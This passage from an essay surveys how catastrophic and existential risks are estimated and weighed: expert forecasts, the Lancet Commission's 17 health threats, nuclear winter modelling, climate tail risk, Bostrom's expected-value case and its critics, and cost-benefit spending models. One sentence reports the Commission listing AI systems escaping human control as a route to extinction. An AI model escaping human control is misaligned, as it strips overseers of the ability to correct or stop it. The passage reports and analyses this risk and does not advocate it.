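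Refusing to use rough probabilities doesn't remove the guesswork, though it is fair to ask for the reasons behind them. A government that lets a technology proceed is assuming that the risk is low enough, even if it never writes down a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to cite either, so waiting for reliable probabilities would have meant ignoring their warning.

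Surveys can also correct false beliefs about what experts think. AI Impacts notes that people often used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. Thousands of survey answers disproved this, even if every probability given was wrong. Repeating the same questions can show whether opinion is shifting, and conditional forecasts like those from 2026 can show which developments people think would make things worse.

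None of these numbers is precise enough for a close decision. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the planner will accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. The planner would go ahead using the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and stop using Hubinger's figure, while the median researcher's 5 percent is almost exactly at the limit. Averaging the estimates wouldn't help, because they cover different events over different periods. But some choices are the same across the whole range. If even a 0.38 percent chance of losing everyone is worth a serious effort to reduce, a government can increase its spending on AI safety without first deciding whose estimate is right.

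## Constructing and using worst-case scenarios

A worst-case scenario can help a government decide how to spend money on preventing catastrophe, because it sets out the steps that lead to one. In a nuclear war scenario, for example, a crisis turns into a war, burning cities send soot high into the atmosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, harvests fail and most of humanity starves. Diplomats can try to keep the crisis from becoming a war, and planners can prepare food reserves in case diplomacy fails. A probability, such as a 1 percent chance of this kind of war, is little help in identifying these measures.

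Suppose a disaster needs five steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance that all five happen is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. Halving the chance of any one step halves the total, whatever the other four probabilities are. Planners can therefore look for the cheapest step to prevent without first agreeing on how likely the disaster is.

Planners usually want to study the worst plausible outcome, which is seldom the worst they can imagine. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes count as plausible.

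### How the Lancet Commission chose 17 threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which presented its findings in Berlin in October 2026, considered hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, led the 35-member Commission with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) reports that a threat had to meet three conditions: it could cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, there were enough data to model it, and governments had enough room to act. The Commission estimates that this loss would be about twice that of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear*.

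The Lancet Commission measured the harm from each threat in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. For each threat, the Commission described a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, and took the difference in DALYs between them. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global* calls this difference "expected amenable" DALYs, meaning the loss that policy could prevent between 2025 and 2100 rather than the total harm a threat will do.

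| Threat | Healthy years that action could save by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low education | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The Commission's members ask readers not to treat these figures as a ranking. They left out heart disease and several cancers, though these cause very many deaths, because they already receive much attention and money, as Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports. They also left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which did not meet the criteria for likelihood and room for action. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* adds that the Commission thought it too early to include mirror life.

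Malicious AI doesn't obviously meet the second condition either, since there is no data from past global AI disasters. The Commission relied on expert judgment instead, including superforecasters' estimates. That seems better than leaving AI out, which would have treated its risk as zero, but the same argument could be made for including mirror life.

### Why malicious AI scores lower than obesity

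The Commission attributes "extinction potential" only to nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI. For nuclear conflict, it cites famine, which would reach regions far from the fighting. For AI, it describes several routes, including new biological weapons, failures that spread through critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. The label "malicious use" is a little misleading, because AI systems could escape human control without anyone acting maliciously.

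AI ranks below obesity in the Commission's estimates, which may seem odd. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the AI figure as about the same as those for obesity and natural pandemics, but the Commission's figure for obesity, 23.1 billion, is more than twice the AI figure. El Espectador reports that the obesity category also covers poor diet and lack of exercise, which may explain the mismatch.

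The obesity figure adds up losses that are more or less under way, since obesity is already harming people in every country. The AI figure is an enormous loss multiplied by a small probability. Suppose extinction struck a world of 9 billion people who each had 45 healthy years left on average. About 400 billion healthy years would be lost, so a policy that made extinction 2.6 percentage points less likely would save an expected 10.4 billion. These inputs are invented, but they show how a threat to everybody can score lower than obesity. The 10.4 billion isn't a forecast of any actual future, since extinction would destroy far more healthy years than that, and none would be lost to AI in a century without an AI disaster.

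The AI figure is also much less certain. The forecasters who advised the Commission disagreed widely about AI. El Espectador notes that the Commission wants extinction risks to get special attention even where their central estimates are lower.

The gap between extinction and obesity widens if the count continues past 2100. A DALY measures a loss to somebody who has lived, so the 400 billion excludes everyone who would have been born later. If the population would otherwise have stayed at 10 billion for the next thousand years, extinction would also prevent 10 trillion years of life, 25 times the 400 billion. Obesity would continue after 2100 too, and at the same yearly rate it would take away about 300 billion healthy years over a thousand years. Later generations could still reduce that loss by finding a cure, but they could not exist to reverse an extinction.

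Healthy years are also a poor measure of existential catastrophes that leave people alive. A permanent world dictatorship with good hospitals would hardly register.

### Nuclear winter as a chain of models

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from a large nuclear war could cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans' warming effect. Three-dimensional models soon gave milder results, and in 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* that the cooling would be more like autumn than winter. Later models, which can follow soot for years, again suggest that the cooling could be severe.

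How long soot stays in the atmosphere depends on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Soot that gets there absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, so it can stay for years. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose in this way from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months.

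Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), writing in *Nature Food*, modelled how soot would cause hunger. They used a climate model to calculate how six amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight, and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. They then estimated how many people each country could no longer feed if international trade stopped. Three of their six cases appear below.

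| War | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States, Russia and allies, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every case, hunger threatens many more people than the explosions kill. Calorie production falls by about 7 percent in the smallest war and about 90 percent in the largest. Eating some of the grain that now goes to livestock would help after a small war but make little difference after the largest.

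The sharpest dispute is about whether the soot would reach the upper air. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated the fires in the smallest of these wars instead of assuming how much smoke they would produce. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, so the effect on climate was small. When the team put 5 million tonnes directly into the upper air, their model gave much the same cooling as earlier studies, so the two sides agree fairly well about the effect of soot at that height.

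Robock and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than a dense Asian city, and had simulated only 40 minutes of fire. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) found that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel there is. Evidence from real fires is inconclusive. Sagan had warned of worse effects from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 than the regional ones that occurred, as the smoke stayed low, but oil well fires differ from city fires.

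The most recent official US assessment is *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the National Academies prepared at Congress's request. It follows the same chain and finds large uncertainties at every step, including what would burn and how much soot would rise. According to *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, a 21-member United Nations panel is now studying the physical and social effects of nuclear war, and its final report is due in 2027.

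None of this shows that nuclear winter would kill everybody. Even in Xia and colleagues' largest war, roughly a billion people still have enough to eat, many of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons* says it is unclear whether humanity could survive a full-scale war. Extinction would require further steps, such as fighting over the remaining food or a second disaster, which researchers have studied much less than the effects on climate.

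The first step has nearly happened several times. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the Commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The Commission judged that international crises are more dangerous than accidents or isolated attacks, and so recommends stronger non-proliferation agreements and smaller arsenals. That advice holds whoever is right about the soot, because preventing a nuclear war also prevents the city fires that would produce it.

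### Climate Endgame

Climate change has the lowest figure in the Commission's table above, about a twelfth of obesity's. The Commission estimates that limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would gain 1.89 billion healthy years. This estimate covers direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution, but doesn't fully count drought, crop losses or people forced to move. If the worst consequences of warming come through famine and conflict, the estimate leaves out most of them.

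Luke Kemp and ten co-authors asked scientists to study these consequences in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They argued that research had neglected warming of 3°C and more, and that nobody had properly examined whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even extinction. They proposed four lines of research: how warming could drive mass extinctions, how it could kill or sicken very large numbers of people, how it could set off chains of political and financial failure, and how to assess these risks together with other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

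"Climate Endgame" gives an example of a causal chain that starts with heat. When the paper was published in 2022, about 30 million people lived in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C. With high emissions and a growing population, that could be 2 billion by 2070, and the affected areas would include two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The heat might weaken the governments that guard the weapons and the laboratories, even though it wouldn't end civilization there by itself.

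Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected in a published letter that climate research already relies too much on implausible scenarios with very high emissions, and that overstating catastrophic risk is also a mistake. The objection has some force, because the 4.4°C in the Commission's comparison matches the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate for its highest-emissions scenario, the kind they call implausible. For intermediate emissions, the panel's 2021 report gives a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C.

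Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks are still neglected and plausible. Warming could exceed the central estimate if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming itself releases more greenhouse gases. Both sides may be right, because scientists have often used high-emissions scenarios to study heat or sea level, but have much less often studied how those changes would then affect food prices, governments and wars.

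Some people also worry that talk of collapse will make the public give up. Kemp and colleagues think it could do the opposite and point out that warnings about nuclear winter strengthened support for disarmament.

### When unlikely extremes dominate the loss

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason to consider extreme outcomes in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument depends on the tail of a probability distribution, the far end where the unlikely outcomes are. In a thin tail, large losses quickly become almost impossible. If the chance of a loss greater than x is e^(−x), the chance is about 1 in 22,000 for a loss greater than 10 and about 1 in 485 million for a loss greater than 20. In a fat tail, the chance might be 1/x², which gives 1 in 100 and 1 in 400 for the same losses.

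Weitzman expected a fat tail because nobody knows exactly how the climate will respond. Even if warming followed a bell curve, scientists would have to estimate the curve's width from limited evidence. Because the curve could be much wider than they think, extreme warming is more likely than any single bell curve would suggest. His very rough guess in 2009 was a 1 percent chance that greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 20°C.

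He combined this with the usual assumption that money matters more to people who have less of it. If γ is 2, the value of an extra dollar quadruples each time consumption halves. Ten halvings would leave people with about a thousandth of what they have now, so an extra dollar would be worth about a million times as much. A one in ten chance of a single halving adds 0.1 × 4, or 0.4, to the expected value of an extra dollar. If each further halving is ten times less likely, ten halvings have a chance of 1 in 10 billion and add only 0.0001. But if the chance of n halvings is 1/(10n³), ten halvings have a chance of 1 in 10,000 and add about 105. The terms keep growing after that, so the sum has no limit.

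This is Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything now to secure one more dollar in such a future. Weitzman didn't take it literally, because he thought a limit on the loss, such as a finite value for the survival of civilization, would have to make the answer finite. But he thought the answer would then depend more on that limit and on the tail than on the moderate outcomes economists usually study.

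William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides a fat tail, it requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. This implies that society would pay an unlimited amount to remove the tiniest chance of ruin, but people don't behave like that towards asteroids. In his own model of the climate and the economy, catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage was very heavy and emissions were not cut. Whether to cut emissions is a choice, and governments can learn from early signs of trouble.

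Nordhaus is right that the expected loss is finite if the possible loss has a limit. Relying on learning is riskier, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and some damage may become unavoidable before anyone recognizes the signs. Weitzman's more modest point still holds. A comparison of 1.8°C with 4.4°C, like the Commission's, leaves out anything hotter, and if the tail is fat, much of the expected loss could come from those higher temperatures.

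### How scenarios mislead

A scenario needs detail to be useful, but every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, yet the average estimate for both was more than three times as high (0.47 percent against 0.14 percent). The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

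The same thing can happen to readers of a detailed story such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about AI systems that speed up AI research. The opposite mistake is to multiply the chances of its steps, find that the story is very unlikely, and conclude there is nothing to worry about. That calculation shows only that one route is unlikely. If twenty independent routes each have a 0.5 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 9.5 percent.

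People also overlook routes to a worst case that nobody has described. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, the share people gave to "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose to only 14 percent. People had left most of the missing causes out of their estimates.

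Lists of global threats have the same weakness. When IHME (2022) announced the Lancet Commission, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and antimicrobial resistance, among other threats. AI wasn't named, though four years later the Commission counted it as one of only two threats with extinction potential. The final list still has gaps. It includes natural pandemics and pathogens designed with the help of AI, but an engineered pandemic in which AI played no part doesn't clearly fit anywhere.

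Other assessments cover different sets of risks. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, RAND's 2024 study for the US government covers six threats, including both natural hazards that the Commission dropped. Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) describes another report that includes asteroids but not supervolcanoes, and adds biodiversity loss. All three lists include climate change, nuclear weapons and some form of AI, but adding up the risks on each would give different totals.

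Planners can cover some of these gaps by looking for measures that would help in several scenarios. A large eruption, a large asteroid impact and a nuclear war could all cause much of their death toll by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. Food reserves, and crops that can grow in cold and dim conditions, would help after any of these disasters, including one that nobody had listed. The Commission left out supervolcanoes partly because it saw too little room for action, but planners can make these preparations even though nobody can stop an eruption.

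## How much weight a small chance of an enormous loss should carry

The further into the future one counts the harm, the more extinction outweighs threats such as obesity. Some philosophers conclude that people who want to help humanity as a whole should put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of almost everything else.

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

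### The expected-value argument

In 2013 Bostrom calculated the value of a small reduction in existential risk. He assumed that a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and that each lives for about 100 years. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 / 100, or 10^16 future lives. One millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 100 million, so lowering existential risk by that much is worth 10^16 × 10^−8, or 100 million lives.

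The argument behind the sum has four premises:

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, an enormous number of people will probably live in the future.
2. Their lives will mostly be good, the value of lives adds up, and a life counts equally whenever it happens and whether or not the person already exists.
3. We should compare actions by their expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.
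4. People today can reduce the chance of existential catastrophe by at least a tiny amount.

It follows that even a tiny reduction in existential risk does more good than almost any ordinary achievement, such as curing a disease.

Bostrom's practical conclusion is "maxipok", the rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are other moral aims. It differs from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk will always remain, so the worst case is always imminent extinction, and maximin would imply that everyone should enjoy themselves while they can. Maxipok does not distinguish between a barely acceptable future and a wonderful one, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential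 Risk* argues against focusing on existential risk alone.

On this view, delay matters much less than safety. If the future could last a billion years, reaching its best period ten million years late would lose about 1 percent of its total value. That delay would be worth accepting if it reduced existential risk by more than 1 percentage point.

### Why the sum depends on a time of perils

The figure of 10^16 lives is based on the assumption that humanity will last a billion years if it avoids catastrophe now. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief that existential risk is high. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe now would save far fewer lives.

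In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

This is 4v if the risk is 20 percent and 999v if it is 0.1 percent. Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but doesn't affect later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

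f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20 percent to 10 is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2 percent to 1, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove but a shorter expected future to protect. Removing all of this century's risk gains only v, the value of one century of human life.

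This greatly lowers Bostrom's estimate. With a billion people alive at a time, v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, cutting this century's risk by 1 in 100 million is worth 10^−8 × 10^9 / 0.2, or 50 lives instead of 100 million. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, existential risk would have to be nearly as low as one in a million per century to reduce the total risk over the Earth's habitable future by even 1 in 100 million.

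The gain is larger if later centuries are more valuable, but high risk limits it. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the square of its number, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk gains about 50,000v when r is 0.2 percent, but only 4.5v when r is 20 percent. Even a lasting reduction can gain little. If every century is instead worth v, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century gains about 0.56v.

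The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose risk is r this century and falls to r₂ in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth about v/r₂, and the gain becomes roughly

f × r × v/r₂.

With f at 10 percent, r at 20 percent and r₂ at 0.1 percent, this is 20v. Now a higher risk today strengthens the case for reducing it. But if the danger lasts for more centuries, humanity has to survive those too, so this century's effort is less likely to bring a long-term benefit. The table, from Thorstad's paper, gives the gain from a 10 percent cut in this century's risk when each dangerous century carries a 20 percent risk.

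| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Someone who thinks the risk is high now can therefore justify Bostrom's conclusion only by assuming a time of perils that is short and ends in very low risk. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, rising wealth or settling space will bring this about. He sets AI aside in a footnote. A commenter on Harris's summary objected that AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to end. Another suggested that a technologically mature civilization could defend itself against every known threat and would no longer have to fear new inventions. A third pointed out that an AI that permanently halved a 20 percent risk would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v. The arithmetic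 is correct, but people who expect AI to end the time of perils are hoping for a far larger reduction.

Nobody knows how low the risk will eventually fall, and the most hopeful possibilities account for most of the expected value of reducing it now. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent per century forever and a 1 percent chance that it falls to one in a million per century after this one. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent then gains about 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000,000v, or 200v. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that critics such as Thorstad give too little weight to uncertainty about their models. This is fair, and allowing for that uncertainty can make the expected value very large again, but almost all of the 200v comes from a possibility that is 99 percent likely to be false.

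### Tiny chances of vast rewards

Judging actions by expected value can mean giving up a guaranteed benefit for an extremely small chance of a sufficiently large one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Bostrom estimates that a civilization of computer-based minds spread through space could contain at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that he is right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save an expected 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20, or 10^30, lives. (Bostrom gives the smaller figure of 10^20.) A government that followed this reasoning would let a billion people die to reduce the risk by an amount far too small to detect.

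One solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, but this can miss a large risk made up of many small ones. If a million independent dangers each have a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent, yet a person who applied the threshold to each danger separately would do nothing.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, tried a milder version in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued a life at $2 million in most cases but at only $50,000 when the yearly chance of the disaster was below one in a million. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) criticizes this change as arbitrary. It can also assign a lower cost to a worse disaster. Posner put the cost of an asteroid that killed everyone at $600 trillion, even after doubling the deaths to allow for people who would never be born. A smaller and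 likelier asteroid that killed a quarter of humanity came to $3 quadrillion, five times as much.

It is also hard to say where a reasonable person should stop accepting worse odds for a bigger reward. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas discuss a chain of choices like this one. Someone can save a million people for certain, but a 99 percent chance of saving ten million seems better, and a roughly 98 percent chance of saving a hundred million seems better still. If each trade multiplies the reward by ten and the chance by 0.99, then after 2,000 trades the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. To avoid ending up there, a person must either turn down a reward ten times larger at some point because the odds are very slightly worse, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

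Nobody has found a satisfying solution to this puzzle, but most decisions about catastrophic risk don't depend on having one. Experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at between 0.38 and 3 percent, and a large national programme might plausibly reduce the total risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is similar in size to an American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years, a risk that people wear seat belts to reduce without being considered fanatical.

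### Unknown effects, and people who may never exist

Even if the sums are right in principle, we may not know which actions reduce existential risk. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Bostrom thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly affect existential risk enough to outweigh the direct benefit, but the effect could be good or bad. Efforts to make humanity safer face the same problem. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth, and Thorstad notes that Ord and others oppose developing it for this reason.

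Some unknown effects cancel out. Asking a stranger for directions might change whom they meet and which children are born, but there is no reason to expect the result to be better or worse for the world. In her work on cluelessness, Greaves distinguishes cases like this from harder ones, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Asteroid deflection is one of the harder cases.

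Preventing extinction has at least one predictable long-term effect, because an extinct species does not come back. It is less certain that a long future would be good. Bostrom argues that if we don't know what is most valuable, we should keep our options open so that wiser descendants can find out. This is a good reason to protect humanity as long as those descendants could change course, but a much weaker one if survival might lead to a future full of suffering that nobody could escape. Bostrom accepts that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

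Many people also reject the second premise, that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss out on anything. On this view, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill about 8 billion people, but reducing the risk by 1 in 100 million would be worth 80 lives instead of 100 million.

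The main difficulty for this view is that large policies affect who is born. If a government burns more coal, people will move to different places, meet different partners and have children at different times. After a few generations, almost no one alive would have existed under a cleaner policy. It is therefore hard to say whom the pollution harmed, however bad the climate becomes. People who hold the view must also explain why it is wrong to create a child who will certainly suffer if there is no reason to create one who will certainly flourish.

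Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on counting future lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe some loyalty to the human future as a project that generations share. We might also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. But *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, points out that such reasons support concern about extinction without making the far future an overwhelming priority. This seems right, since loyalty to a shared project doesn't grow a thousandfold when the project could include a thousand times as many people.

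Discounting also reduces the value placed on the future. If each year counts for 1 percent less than the one before, endless equally good years are worth only about 100 years today. Bostrom's 10^16 lives then count as a billion, and his tiny reduction in risk is worth ten lives. But at that rate, one death now would matter more than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years' time, and many philosophers see no reason why the date should matter so much. Discounting the future because it might not happen is easier to justify. Thorstad's model already does this, since a constant risk of 20 percent a century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.2 percent a year.

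### The case for people alive today

Most of these disputes don't matter if preventing catastrophe is worth the cost for people who are already alive. Posner made an early case of this kind using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An asteroid strike that would cause a $3 quadrillion loss has a yearly chance of about 1 in 250,000, so the expected loss is $12 billion a year. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) explains that this yearly figure, not the total loss, should be compared with yearly spending on protection. Posner reported that about $4 million a year was spent on assessing and avoiding asteroids.

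Parson agrees that the world should do more about asteroids but criticizes the general method. A large expected loss doesn't show how much safety another dollar would buy, and if nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero. The method is also unreliable for very unlikely disasters. Posner estimated that a particle collider would have net benefits of $400 million, not counting the risk that it would destroy the Earth. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss was $500 million, so the collider was not worth building. With another published limit of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss was $10 million.

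Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to specific policies. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Ord's estimates to put the risk of one from AI, nuclear war or engineered pandemics at about 1.85 percent over the next decade. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over the decade on measures such as better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume this spending would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

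The world will have fewer than 9 billion people during that time, so a global catastrophe would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If all the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion now. This is well above the cost, even without counting people in other countries. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are alive now, and their share alone exceeds $400 billion.

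The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgment, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same cautious values, the programme would fail the test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. If a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people were no more likely than that, the risk would be about 0.13 percent a decade, and the programme would have to remove more than three-quarters of it to reduce it by 0.1 points.

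Spending to reduce pandemic risk is easier to defend because pandemics have happened before. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The measures Shulman and Thornley recommend would cost less than that.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates what society should pay to make AI safer. The calculation starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 percent of GDP.

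People should pay that much only if the money would remove the whole risk. In Jones's main example, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and spending at least 1 percent was justified in 65 percent of the runs. Jones places no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

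In a third of the runs, though, the best amount was zero. Jones shows that this happens roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main example, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 works out at about 0.05 percent a decade if the risk is spread evenly, which lowers the product to about 0.15. A person who accepted that estimate and Jones's other assumptions would spend nothing. The zero is partly a result of how he models spending, because he leaves out the possibility that a few cheap measures would be unusually effective. Even so, future generations matter more to the argument when the risk is low.

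Governments can't assess each catastrophe separately and add up the results. If eight threats each justified spending 15 percent of GDP, the total would exceed GDP. An American Economic Association article describes a method for assessing all the possible disasters together, because preventing one changes how much people would pay to prevent the next.

Shulman and Thornley think that governments should use cost-benefit analysis even if longtermists are right about ethics. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies permanently cut off from the rest of the world. Voters would soon remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, and to last. Longtermists could still try to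 persuade the public to pay for extra measures, such as refuges that would help survivors rebuild.

### Who decides what humanity's potential is?

Cremer and Kemp make the more basic objection that the usual definition of existential risk contains a contested ideal. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future should often determine what we do now. Their clearest example is Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom would place that future in the same broad class as extinction in a nuclear war.

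Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these values. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the field's money comes from very rich donors. This small group's unusual ideas matter to other people because some of its members now influence British government policy and United Nations reports. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the question of what makes a future good, and they want a much wider range of people to judge which risks are worth taking.

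They acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be correct. Bostrom also gives a partial answer in his 2013 paper, arguing that uncertainty about values is a reason to keep humanity's options open. He adds that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, and that most people would probably support reducing the risk if they thought about it carefully. But he gives great weight to technological power, and this isn't neutral because some people would prefer a simpler world.

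If researchers removed values from the definition and counted only deaths, they would miss a permanent dictatorship that killed very few people, even though most people would want to prevent one. Cost-benefit analysis isn't neutral either. It depends on how much people are willing to pay, and the rich are willing to pay more than the poor. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation also counts only American lives.

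The disagreement could affect real decisions. Suppose people in every country voted to give up some powerful technology forever, and humanity lived well but never reached technological maturity. Under Bostrom's classification, this would be an existential catastrophe, but under a more democratic approach, it could be a choice people were entitled to make.

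## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

People can't prepare for a dangerous technology, or decide to give it up, unless somebody foresees it. In September 1933 Rutherford dismissed the hope of releasing atomic energy as "moonshine" (Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom*, 1933). Szilard disagreed, and the remark led him to the idea of the chain reaction that same month.

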